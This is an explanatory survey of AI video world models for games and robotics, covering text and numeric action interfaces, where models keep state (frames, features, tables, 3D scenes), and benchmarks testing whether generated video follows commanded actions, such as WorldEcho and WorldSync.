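Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. Users can still use the keyboard, but they can now also type changes throughout a session to introduce events and new characters or alter the weather and the camera. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page recommends a single opening description followed by simple live prompts. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), describes a user's video in which a mouse in a suit stands on a tea table. The user types that the mouse grows wings and then that it flies, and it takes off and lands on a coffee cup. The user can also steer the mouse with the keys.

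The user types both an event, the mouse growing wings, and an action, the mouse flying, into the same text box. This blurs Genie 3's distinction between events and actions. Google DeepMind's list of limitations for Genie 4 also omits "limited action space", but the page gives no success rates for written actions, so the omission doesn't show that the problem is solved. The list still includes interactions between several independent agents, and according to the page, objects can shift or change after multiple complex edits.

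Like the second LingBot-World, Genie 4 works with a language model. Google DeepMind's Gemini models interpret the prompts and plan as the world changes. 虎嗅网 identifies the real-time planner as Gemini 3.8 Flash and gives the example of a fire on a kitchen stove, where smoke should come next, then the sprinklers, and the people in the room should react. A video model that only continues the picture can easily lose this sequence, but a planner can supply each stage in turn.

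Google DeepMind also shows an early use in robotics. Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. The robot in the video therefore acts on written instructions, an advance on SIMA's navigation commands. But such captions describe what the robot does at each step, so if they always describe success, the video can show a plan working without testing whether a real robot could carry it out. This is a single example, and Google DeepMind calls the work exploratory.

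Sources disagree about how long a session can last. Google DeepMind's page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". 虎嗅网, citing The Verge, reports that a scene can stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, also reports an increase from about one minute to two. Google DeepMind had promised a few minutes when it announced Genie 3, so neither figure improves on that.

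### Addressing the text to someone

An instruction typed for the whole scene can be ambiguous. If two men are standing in a street, it is unclear which one "he waves" refers to. The company Runway addresses this with a format called WorldPrompt. Its post *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026) presents the format and describes a model that generates video with sound in real time.

WorldPrompt separates what stays the same from what changes. The lasting part is a first frame and a written description of the scene, its subjects and its laws. Subjects are the people or things that can take part in events. Laws cover things such as gravity, a character's abilities and the camera's point of view. The changing part is a stream of text actions, each with a start time and an end time, and each addressed to either one subject or the scene itself. Actions can overlap. The camera has a separate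 input, which gives numbers for its movement and rotation in every frame.

Runway's example is a chat on a street corner:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene | A wet pavement with brick buildings and yellow autumn leaves |
| First subject | A street sweeper in an orange vest, on the left, with a broom and dustpan |
| Second subject | A woman in a green trench coat, walking down the pavement |
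| Law | Gravity is like Earth's, and the camera follows the woman |
| Actions for the sweeper | Sweeps leaves, points forward, sweeps again; gives directions aloud |
| Actions for the woman | Walks; says "Excuse me" and later thanks him |

Speech counts as an action, so the sweeper can talk and point at the same time. A single prompt for the scene could also describe all of this, but the network would have to work out who does what and when. WorldPrompt specifies this with the address and the times, which also let the user change one person's behaviour without rewriting everyone else's.

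The format separates actions from events better than Genie 3 does by using keys for actions and text for events. "Thrusts the spear" is addressed to a character and "the sunset fades into a starry night" to the scene, though both are ordinary sentences. In one of Runway's clips, a player controls a survivor crossing a desert while a second user, the director, makes the campfire flare up and night fall. A developer training an agent in this world could restrict the agent to text addressed to its own character.

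Restricting the address would not be enough, however. The agent could still write that its character lifts a lorry, and the model would have to show the attempt failing. WorldPrompt's laws can state such limits, but a written law helps only if the model follows it. Runway's examples show that the model can follow the format, but they do not measure how often it does or what happens when an action conflicts with a law.

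Even this system still needs controls other than words. A moving camera needs a new position 24 times a second, which is too fast for anyone to type. Users can also assign frequent actions to keys, as in LingBot-World 2.0. In both models, text lets users ask for more kinds of actions, while keys and numbers remain practical for quick or continuous movement.

### One vocabulary for robots and cars

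The Qwen Team go further and use language as the common action interface for robot arms, humanoids, cars and indoor navigation. Their model, Qwen-RobotWorld, has a 20-billion-parameter video network and a frozen seven-billion-parameter encoder for the instructions. The training set has about 8.6 million clips with text, 70% of them from robots, vehicles and people handling objects. It covers more than 20 kinds of body and over 500 categories of action.

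To turn this mixture into text, an annotation model describes each clip in three layers. The first states the goal. The second breaks the action into steps, with the direction, the estimated speed and force, and the camera's viewpoint. The third describes the visible consequences, such as an object moving or changing shape. The model then condenses these into a long caption of 50 to 100 words and a short one of 15 to 30. Training uses each version half the time, so Qwen-RobotWorld learns to accept both detailed specifications and brief commands. Another language model checks the captions, people review some of them, and weak ones go back for rewriting.

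For vehicle data, the researchers first converted each recording into a list of positions in a common format. They cut the recording into clips of two to eight seconds wherever the vehicle began a new manoeuvre, then wrote captions from the path. For indoor navigation, they collected 6,064 simulated walks that came with written directions.

The third layer is a problem for the idea that these captions are actions. The long captions deliberately include the physical outcome, so a user who supplies one has already specified whether the cup was lifted. This can help when generating training videos, but it defeats the purpose of a simulator meant to predict whether a grasp works. The short captions mostly avoid this problem because they keep only the viewpoint, the actor and the main action, but they omit the details of the movement that would help determine the result.

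The captions are also mostly based on the video, rather than translated one by one from the robot's recorded commands. A camera does not measure force, so the force in a caption is the annotation model's estimate from the video. Converting actions to text therefore makes different robots' data compatible partly by discarding the exact details in their motor commands.

Qwen-RobotWorld did well on four benchmarks against other models that generate video from text. It scored 4.60 on EWMBench, which compares robot videos for scene consistency, motion and meaning, and the runner-up scored 4.05. That benchmark has only 21 samples, so the ranking could easily change with a larger set. Qwen-RobotWorld also had the highest total on DreamGen Bench, 4.952 against 4.758, although two other models followed instructions for new robot behaviours better.

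On WorldModelBench, Qwen-RobotWorld scored lower for following instructions than two general video generators. It scored 2.33 out of 3, the best of the six models built for robots and similar uses, while Google's Veo 3 scored 2.52 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 scored 2.50. Their totals were also higher, at 9.25 and 9.27 against 8.99. These results support the claim that general video models have already learned a great deal about what words mean, but training on millions of robot clips was not enough for Qwen-RobotWorld to beat these two at following instructions.

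None of these rankings compares written actions to motor commands in the same model. They also don't show how much the robot, driving and navigation data helped each other. Measuring that would require training the same network on each type alone. The Qwen Team's claim that the different fields reinforce one another is plausible, but it is based on the results of the combined model.

A more direct test of the written interface keeps the starting picture the same and changes one keyword in the instruction. In the Qwen Team's three examples, the keyword was the object, the destination or the type of action, and the video changed to match. In another example, one instruction worked for four kinds of robot, including a single arm and a humanoid. These examples show that the model can distinguish the words and apply them to more than one kind of robot, but three pairs are too few to estimate how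 often it gets them right.

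## The view that state should not be kept in video frames

Users of Genie 4 can type almost any action, but Google DeepMind warns that objects may shift or change after several complex edits. Better ways of writing actions won't fix this if the model has no reliable place to store their effects. In most of the systems described so far, the only record of the world is the recent video, sometimes with a few older frames. Two groups of researchers think the record should be kept elsewhere. One group predicts abstract features of a scene instead of generating images. The other keeps an explicit state, a record of objects and their properties outside the frames, and uses the video model only to draw it.

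### Predicting features instead of pixels

The first group follows Yann LeCun, who set out the idea in 2022 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun argues that much of the detail in a picture is unpredictable and irrelevant. A video model has to draw the leaves on a tree, even though nobody can predict where each one will be in two seconds and a robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to know. LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which one network turns observations into features and another predicts the features of whatever is hidden or comes next. The features can leave out the leaves and keep, for example, the path of a moving ball.

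Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, applied this to more than a million hours of internet video. The result is the encoder that several latent action projects later borrowed. During training, software hides patches of a clip, and the network predicts the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones:

loss = | P(E(x), positions of the hidden patches) − E′(y) |

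Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the clip itself, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a slowly changing copy of E that supplies the targets.

An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would be useless, but it would minimise this loss because the predictor would always be right. Researchers call this collapse. They try to prevent it by using the slow copy and blocking the training signal from flowing into that copy, but this doesn't always work. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes an early phase in which the loss drops quickly while the features are still useless for other tasks, because the copy is too similar to the main encoder. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a feature model is learning anything.

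To add actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The new model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the features of the frames so far, the state of the robot's hand and an action of seven numbers. It predicts the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The action is the change in the hand's measured position, rotation and grip, so in training the model receives the movement that happened, which can differ from the one commanded.

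The system plans towards a picture of the goal, as EgoWM does, but it compares predicted features instead of generated frames. It samples many possible actions, keeps those that come closest to the goal, samples again around them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions. In the second laboratory, they also planned with a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, that they had trained to accept robot actions. The table gives success rates from ten trials per laboratory.

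| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC's clearest advantage is speed. On the same graphics card, it chose an action in 16 seconds while Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC tried ten times as many candidates. The success rates are harder to interpret because there were few trials, Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from, and video models for robots have improved a great deal since then. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at placing the cup than at grasping it, even though placing includes grasping. One possible reason is that for placing, a person supplied two extra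 pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. With those pictures, the model did not have to do the long-range planning itself. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

### A smaller model that learns its own features

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, another paper with LeCun as co-author, train the encoder and the action-conditioned predictor together from raw frames. Their model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one processor. It reduces each frame to a vector z of 192 numbers and uses a loss with two terms:

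loss = ‖predicted zₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the prediction error, and the second prevents collapse without a slow copy. The second term takes the vectors Z from a batch of frames, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and measures how far their distribution along each direction is from a standard bell curve. An encoder that gives every frame the same vector scores very badly, because all its projections along a given direction have the same value. In practice only the weight λ needs tuning, whereas PLDM, an earlier model that also learns its features from scratch, has six weights to tune.

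All the tests were in simulation. LeWorldModel was better at pushing a T-shaped block into position than both PLDM and DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better than LeWorldModel on the easiest test, in which a dot has to go through a door into another room.

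The features may not have caused that last failure, since a simple formula could recover the dot's position from them almost perfectly. The planner might have. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied similar models with a controller that carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one. Plans are usually scored by their predicted end, which this controller never directly reaches. Scoring each plan at the point where the controller stops fixed the results on the block and two-room tasks. But Maes and colleagues carried out their plans in full, so this problem can't explain their result.

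The roboticist animajumdar (2026) raises a deeper doubt in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, asking whether features that are easy to predict are also the ones a robot needs. In the cube task, a small network could recover the gripper's position from LeWorldModel's features with a correlation of 0.998, but the correlation for its rotation about the vertical axis was 0.213. A gripper in the right place can easily miss a cube if its angle is wrong. With DINO-WM's features, the correlation for rotation was 0.917.

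Maes and colleagues also measured how much the prediction error rose when something impossible happened. The error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. This suits a task like pushing blocks, but it would be a problem in a world where actions can change colours, such as painting a door.

Neither model keeps a lasting record. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from four-second clips, and LeWorldModel's predictor uses at most three past frames, so nothing in their training rewards retaining information about an object that left the view a minute ago. Predicting features instead of video frames greatly reduces the computation needed for planning, but it doesn't by itself make the effects of actions last.

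Such models are also hard to use as simulators in practice. Robot policies usually take camera images as input, so a simulator for testing them has to produce images. LeCun's argument convinced animajumdar until a project that used Google's Veo to evaluate robot policies, and animajumdar now expects video models to dominate robotics for two or three years. But animajumdar would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component over about five years, because predicting every pixel makes less sense as tasks stretch to minutes or hours.

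### Writing each outcome into a table

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ONEIRA*, published in October, keep the pictures but move the state out of them. They divide each step into two parts:

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

oₖ ~ p(o | sₖ)

The first line updates the state s after an action a, and the second draws a video o of the new state. In Oneira, the state is a table. A coding agent (a language model that can use software tools, here Claude Opus 4.8) and a small conventional engine update it. The video model computes only the second line.

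Suppose the first picture shows a red apple on a table, and the user wants someone to pick it up. The agent first lists the objects that matter. Perception software then finds the ground a person could walk on and fits a three-dimensional box around each object. Each object gets a row with its name, position, size and orientation, whether it is present, and a state of 0, 1 or 2. State 0 is the default, and accompanying text explains what 1 and 2 mean, such as "on fire".

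Next, the agent reads the table and the current frame and writes a plan. The plan names the object, the kind of action, when the action should begin in the coming ten-second segment, how close the camera should get, and any other objects that will change as a side effect. Before the video model generates any frames, the engine applies a fixed rule to the affected rows. It changes the state number of an object that stays where it is and marks an object that leaves as absent.

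The engine then renders the table along the camera's path as a crude animation of coloured boxes on a grid, where the apple's box disappears at the planned moment. It also writes a caption for each part of the segment. For the moment of the action, it writes that the hand takes the apple and that the apple is no longer there. A fine-tuned version of MiniMax H3, the generator that Dianjing also uses, turns the animation and captions into realistic video. The system can also give the generator older frames of the same place, after discarding any that conflict with the table.

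The next segment starts from the last frame and the updated table. When new objects come into view, software adds them to the table, and the user can act on them from then on. An object that someone has moved gets a new box once it comes to rest in view.

This arrangement settles the outcome in advance, as Qwen-RobotWorld's long captions do. Once the engine has marked the apple absent, the hand in the video is not supposed to drop it. So Oneira can make the consequences of an action last, but it can't test whether a grasp would succeed.

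Yang and colleagues built their own benchmark, with 100 cases that test actions and 50 that test memory. In the memory cases, the camera turns away after an action and later returns to the same spot.

| Model | Requested action happens | Right object changes | Changed state visible on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneira | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

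Oneira's advantage in choosing the right object is convincing. Half of the action cases contain several identical objects, and removing the boxes from the animation lowered the score for choosing the right object from 0.82 to 0.61.

The evidence on memory is less clear. In this test, the original H3 had the same number of older frames as Oneira but no table. It passed 34 of the 50 cases (0.68), while Oneira passed 40. The judge, a vision-language model, was given only the final frame and the text of the action, so an apple that had disappeared by accident could count as a success. Yang and colleagues also didn't repeat the memory test without the table, which would have separated its effect from that of the older frames and the extra training. Even with a table, a fifth of Oneira's final frames failed to show the change, and a correct record helps only if the video model draws what is in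 it.

### A fixed 3D scene with a character in it

*Animate Any Character in Any World* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) stores the place outside the frames but not what happens in it. Its system, AniX, starts from a 3D scene made of many small coloured blobs that can be drawn from any viewpoint, and a character shown from four sides. The user types an instruction such as "The character is running forward". AniX works out a suitable camera path, renders the scene along it, and uses a video model to add the character performing the action. The video model also receives the previous clip, so the movement continues smoothly.

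The 3D scene acts as a spatial memory, so whenever the camera returns to a street corner, the rendering shows the same corner. On the WorldScore benchmark, AniX scored 84.6 for static scenes and 77.2 for dynamic ones, compared with 69.9 and 61.1 for the best other systems. However, the first Hunyuan-GameCraft scored higher for 3D consistency, 85.9 to AniX's 83.6, even though it works without a supplied 3D scene.

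AniX also shows that actions written in language fit well with this kind of memory. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on *Grand Theft Auto V* clips of basic movements such as running, yet the character can also salute, make a phone call or play a guitar. But the scene itself never changes, so if the character knocks over a chair, only the video records it, and the next rendering of the scene will show the chair upright.

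### A cup moved while off camera

Suppose a cup is on a kitchen table. The camera turns to the hall, and the user types that someone in the kitchen puts the cup on a shelf. A minute later the camera turns back. To show the cup on the shelf, the system must have stored its new position, even though no frame has shown it.

In an ordinary video model, only the typed sentence indicates that the cup has moved. Every frame of the kitchen in the model's memory shows the cup on the table, so the model would have to retain the sentence for a minute and give it more weight than the frames. A better memory for frames could make the model more likely to show the cup in the wrong place. Matrix-Game 3.0, for example, retrieves earlier frames that overlap with the current view, and here those frames would lead it to show the cup back on the table.

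A JEPA has the same difficulty. Its features would have to include the position of an unseen cup, but training compares them only with the features of frames in which the cup doesn't appear.

In AniX, someone would have to edit the 3D scene, since the instruction alone leaves it as it was.

Oneira comes closest, because its table has a row for the cup whether or not the camera can see it. However, when an object moves, the published version records that it has left its old place but adds its new position only after a generated frame shows it. If the camera is in the hall, no frame shows the cup on the shelf. Its row would record that it is no longer on the kitchen table, but not that it is on the shelf, and the video model might never draw it again. Letting the agent write the new position directly would fix this case. Changes that leave an object in place are already easier. If someone lights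 a candle in the kitchen, Oneira's table will still list it as lit when the camera returns.

### The reply from those who keep state in frames

Builders of pure video models reply that memory can emerge without such a record. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, they described its consistency as an emergent capability and argued that worlds generated frame by frame are richer and more dynamic than those that depend on an explicit 3D model. H3's score of 0.68 with a few older frames and no table gives this reply some support.

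Storing state in frames also means that nobody has to decide in advance what to record. If the cup falls and tea spreads across the floor, the frames contain the puddle, its shape and the broken handle, whereas Oneira's row for the cup has a position and one of three state numbers. Oneira's training covers 12 kinds of action, and Yang and colleagues list the discrete action space among its limitations.

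A coding agent could remove some of these restrictions. Yang and colleagues describe two other recent systems, Code World Model and Programmable World Model, in which the agent also programs the rules by which objects change. The world can then contain anything the agent writes down, though that is still less than a camera would record. Memory that emerges from frames can hold only what the frames have shown, so it doesn't help with the cup on the shelf. A serious simulator probably needs both state written by an agent and memory that emerges from frames.

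### PAN: several levels of representation, checked against video

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) propose combining abstract state with generated video. They argue that a world model should simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world" so that an agent can compare plans before acting. Their proposed design, PAN (physical, agentic and nested), has a state that mixes continuous features with discrete symbols, a language model as part of the predictor, and a training loss that compares predictions with real observations.

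*PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents state as tokens separate from the video frames. An encoder turns a short stretch of video into features. A language model takes these features, the earlier history and an action written in ordinary language, and outputs 256 tokens that represent the next state. A video generator based on Wan2.1 turns these tokens into the next stretch of video. Training compares that video with the real one, whereas a JEPA is trained by comparing predicted features with the features of the real video.

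They offer three replies to LeCun. The first is that reconstruction needn't be perfect to be useful, because it ties the features to something real. If the encoder throws away a detail that matters, the error will show up in the video. They cite a theorem from Xing and colleagues to the effect that a model that reconstructs observations well must also predict features well, while the reverse need not hold. (They describe the reconstruction loss as a lower bound on the feature loss, but this conclusion would require an upper bound.)

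Their second reply is that PAN, while generating one chunk of video, receives the previous chunk only in a partly noisy form. The noise hides fine detail, like the leaves on the tree, so the generator has to rely more on things that persist, such as the layout of the room. Third, they argue that preventing collapse requires extra loss terms and delicate tuning. This was a fair criticism of PLDM, which has six loss weights, but it applies much less to LeWorldModel, which has one.

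PAN doesn't really test the first reply, because Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and the language model frozen throughout. Only the video generator and a set of query vectors, which extract the 256 tokens from the language model, learned from the reconstruction error, so training could not make the encoder keep a detail it was already discarding.

The planning results are more persuasive. A vision-language model proposed actions in robot and tabletop scenes, PAN generated the outcome of each, and the vision-language model chose the action whose outcome best advanced the goal. This raised task success by 26.7% on open-ended tasks and 23.4% on structured ones, compared with the same planner alone. Some other world models made the planner worse on certain tasks. PAN also scored highest among the models tested for consistency over long rollouts, at 64.1%, though a member of the PAN team developed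 the benchmark's evaluation framework. Liu and colleagues still report drift and invented objects, and say written actions can't express the continuous forces needed for fine manipulation.

PAN would have a better chance of keeping track of the cup than a model that remembers only frames, because its history includes the written actions as well as the states. When the camera came back to the kitchen, the sentence about the shelf would still be available to the language model if it was written within the last ten rounds, which is all the history covers. After that, the tokens for each new state could still carry the cup's position forward, though nothing in the training specifically requires them to.

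## Do the models follow the action they are given?

A video model can generate good-looking video that doesn't follow its commands, and someone watching a single clip won't notice. This can happen with key presses, motor commands or sentences, because the cause is usually in the training data.

### Why a model can ignore the action

Suppose a robot arm has to go round a box to reach a cup. In the training recordings, skilled operators go left in 99% of scenes like this one and right in the other 1%. The entropy of a choice measures, in bits, how uncertain it is:

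H = −0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

If the operators had gone left and right equally often, the entropy would be 1 bit. Entropy limits what the action can add to a prediction. Given the past, the information that an action A carries about the next frames is:

I(A; next frames | past) = H(A | past) − H(A | past, next frames) ≤ H(A | past)

A model that ignores the command and shows the arm going left 99% of the time therefore loses at most 0.08 bits per choice, which is very little compared with everything else it has to predict in a video. But a user who sends the arm right half the time will get the wrong video in about half of the trials. Current models are trained to minimise squared error rather than bits, but training also averages this error over the recordings, so the rare turn to the right still contributes little.

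Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, turn this into a measure of control, defined as how much better a model predicts the true next state when it receives the action than when it averages over all the actions a policy might take. They prove that this improvement can't exceed the information I above, and conclude that expert data imposes a limit that a larger model can't overcome. The proof supports a narrower claim, because it compares the two quantities under the same policy. It limits how much action following a test on expert behaviour can detect, but doesn't rule out that a model trained on expert data could extrapolate correctly to other actions.

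Their experiments are better evidence that such models extrapolate badly. In a simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and the score is the share of the pusher's true pixels that the model puts in the right place. When a weak policy controlled the robot, a model trained on 3,000 expert episodes scored 0.267, and one trained on 300,000 scored only 0.275. Adding 500 episodes to the 3,000 raised the score to 0.485 when a program collected them by seeking out situations that were rare in the existing data and actions that left a recognisable effect. Adding 500 episodes collected by any of three other methods gave scores between 0.222 and 0.272.

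The model learned more about the pusher than about the block from the chosen episodes. When the test policy pushed the block away from its goal, the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes predicted the block's position better, scoring 0.282 against 0.201 for the model trained on the chosen episodes. All the tests were in simulation.

### Seeing an action and imposing one

An action can also mislead a model by carrying information about something the camera didn't record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model is trained on recordings of the expert, but its data don't include the prize's location beforehand. Whichever box the expert opens, the recording shows a prize, so the model predicts a prize for either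 box, even when someone picks one at random.

The model has learned the probability of a prize given that the expert opened box a. A simulator needs the probability of a prize if someone from outside makes box a the choice, which statisticians write as do(a):

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the result. More balanced choices don't remove it. The model is still wrong even though the expert opens each box half the time and the choice therefore carries a full bit of information.

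Robot recordings can have the same fault. If an operator knows which drawers are locked and pulls only the others, a model will learn that pulling a handle opens a drawer. In GameNGen's *Doom*, enemies appeared when a player fired at nothing, which fits the same pattern.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the two probabilities are equal if the model can observe everything that influenced the expert's choice, and that rich observations often come close to meeting this condition. Video is a rich observation, so the problem should be worst when the model has a short memory or when the expert can feel or know something the camera can't show. Choosing actions at random also removes the problem, which is another advantage of the randomised *Minecraft* play used to train GameFactory.

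### Measuring whether a model follows

EgoWM's score compares tracked outlines of objects in real and generated video, but other measures of action following need no real video for comparison. *CAER* (2026) measures how strongly a model depends on the action by how much its prediction changes when the action is blanked out. This is easy to compute, but a model that always moved the arm the wrong way would also get a high score. *EchoWM* (2026) describes WBench, a benchmark for interactive worlds, as combining navigation and action following into one of five scores, so the overall average can stay high when control is poor.

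*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models show failure when an action should fail. The researchers keep the first frame of a successful robot episode and change the action so that, for example, the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early or overshoots. Vision-language models judge the videos, and their judgements agreed with those of human annotators more than 85% of the time. The table gives percentages for some of the 12 models.

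| Model | Form of action | Completes the task under normal actions | Shows failure when the action should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Numbers | 14 | 49 |
| Same, further trained on the GR-1 humanoid | Numbers | 92 | 23 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Numbers | 18 | 13 |
| Same, further trained on the GR-1 humanoid | Numbers | 92 | 13 |
| Cosmos, 14 billion parameters | Numbers | 54 | 15 |
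| Cosmos, 14 billion parameters | Text | 76 | 31 |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58 | 87 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 36 |

Further training on mostly successful episodes made the smaller DreamDojo far better at normal tasks and less than half as likely to show a failure. The larger version did no better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards success, which comes from the first picture and outweighs the action.

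The text models did better overall, but this is weak evidence for written actions. Their prompts describe a fault such as a weak grip, so they have to draw what the text says, while a model that receives numbers has to work out that the grip is too weak. Wan 2.1 may also lead partly because it has difficulty showing a recognisable success, as Yang and colleagues suspected in a pilot study. The percentages are consistent with about 40 cases per model, so small differences mean little.

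### WorldEcho

MiraBench assumes that its altered actions would fail but has no recordings of their outcomes. WorldEcho, an August 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, supplies such recordings. It contains 1,750 action sequences for 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. One of its five groups of sequences repeats an expert's actions. The other four use off-expert actions, which are valid but which skilled demonstrators rarely or never took.

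| Group | Source of the actions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated action | The expert's actions from this starting state | A baseline close to the training data |
| Cross-state replay | An expert's actions from a different starting state | Checks whether the effect depends on the situation |
| Local perturbation | The expert's actions with small changes | Checks sensitivity to nearby alternatives |
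| Policy rollout | Actions chosen by a trained policy | Covers the mistakes that policies make |
| Feasible-space sampling | Valid actions from the whole range | Checks control in general |

The researchers discard off-expert actions that the robot couldn't carry out and replay the rest in the simulator from the same starting state. This shows what actually happens after each sequence of actions, including failed attempts. The world model then generates its own video from the same starting picture and actions.

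A video passes WorldEcho's visual integrity test only if the picture is sharp enough, the motion is smooth, the robot's hands are visible, and the arms do not blur, break or disappear.

The other measure is how closely the hands follow the true path. A separate network estimates each hand's position p and rotation from the generated video and from the true one. For a pair of frames, the error is:

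d = √( w₁² · ‖p̂ − p‖² + w₂² · θ² )

Here p̂ is the position in the generated video, θ is the angle between the two rotations, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. WorldEcho uses dynamic time warping to pair the frames that match best, even if one video runs slightly ahead of the other, and averages the error over these pairs. This average is an equivalent distance. A video that fails any visual check instead receives a fixed error of 30 centimetres. Chen and colleagues call this combined measure the integrity-gated error.

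Six models were each fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations: Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict2.5, Cosmos3, DreamDojo, Motus and LingBot-VA. All six did worse when tested on off-expert actions. Depending on the model, the gated error rose by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, the path error alone rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the failed videos were smooth and plausible but showed a movement that had not been commanded.

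These results support the roboticists' demand that a simulator show the effects of exact commands, but they also show that a model that accepts such commands may still not show their effects correctly. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to evaluate a new policy, because an imperfect policy does things much of the time that an expert would not.

The path measure seems sound. On real videos, the network that locates the hands was off by 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on average. For 40 generated clips, the path error had a correlation of −0.83 with people's ratings of how well the motion matched. However, the measure covers only the hands, so GE-Sim 2.0, which moved its arms as commanded but left a towel on the table, could do well on WorldEcho. Because of the time warping, the measure also does not penalise movements that come too early or too late, though timing could matter for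 catching a ball or handing over a cup.

### WorldSync's three remedies

Chen and colleagues then built WorldSync, a model based on the general video generator Wan2.2, with three changes to its training.

They first added simulated examples of all four kinds of off-expert action to the expert demonstrations. They also mixed in a few recordings of real robots to keep the pictures realistic.

They then added a helper network, the Action-Forcing Expert, which predicts the future position, rotation and grip of both hands from features inside the video network. It never receives the actions, so it can predict accurately only if those features contain the motion that the actions cause. The researchers use its prediction errors to train the video network too, and remove the helper after training.

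The last remedy, Intervention-Effect supervision, uses pairs of recordings that start from the same picture and instruction but follow different actions, A and B. The video network starts from the same pure noise in both cases. If v is its predicted direction from noise to clean video and z is the true clean video, the extra loss is:

loss = ‖ (v_A − v_B) − (z_A − z_B) ‖²

The noise cancels out, leaving only the effect of changing the action. A network that ignores the action predicts no difference between A and B, and this loss penalises it for that. The ordinary loss would penalise it only slightly whenever one of the actions was rare.

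The researchers measured the effect of each remedy on a subset of the tasks:

| Training | Gated error (cm) | Path error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data only | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Wider data | 2.64 | 2.04 |
| Wider data and paired actions | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Wider data and helper network | 2.32 | 1.72 |
| All three | 1.93 | 1.38 |

The wider data accounts for more than half of the improvement. The researchers added the kinds of data one at a time, and the largest drop came from the policy rollouts, which they added last. A different order might have given a different result.

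The six other models also improved with the wider data, though on the full benchmark only DreamDojo came close to WorldSync:

| Model | Gated error, expert data (cm) | Gated error, wider data (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| WorldSync | not tested | 2.34 |
| WorldSync with robot pretraining | not tested | 2.28 |
| DreamDojo | 3.13 | 2.37 |
| Ctrl-World | 3.79 | 2.93 |
| Motus | 7.08 | 3.71 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 5.51 | 4.45 |
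| LingBot-VA | 5.72 | 4.46 |
| Cosmos3 | 9.89 | 7.99 |

WorldSync's lead over DreamDojo is too small to mean much. It ranks first because fewer of its videos fail the visual checks. Its path error without robot pretraining is 1.76 centimetres, which is worse than DreamDojo's 1.51 and Cosmos-Predict2.5's 1.27. In its favour, the basic version of WorldSync had none of the first-person human video that DreamDojo started with. The helper network and the paired actions are useful, but varied data is the remedy with the strongest evidence.

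Chen and colleagues' nine ways of feeding in commands also differed in path error when they all used the same varied data. Adaptive normalisation in every block had an error of 1.37 centimetres, the runner-up had 2.39, and the other seven, including all three that draw the commands into the picture, had between 3.02 and 3.42. This is evidence against drawing the commands, but these three methods marked only the hands, whereas DOPPEL renders the whole robot.

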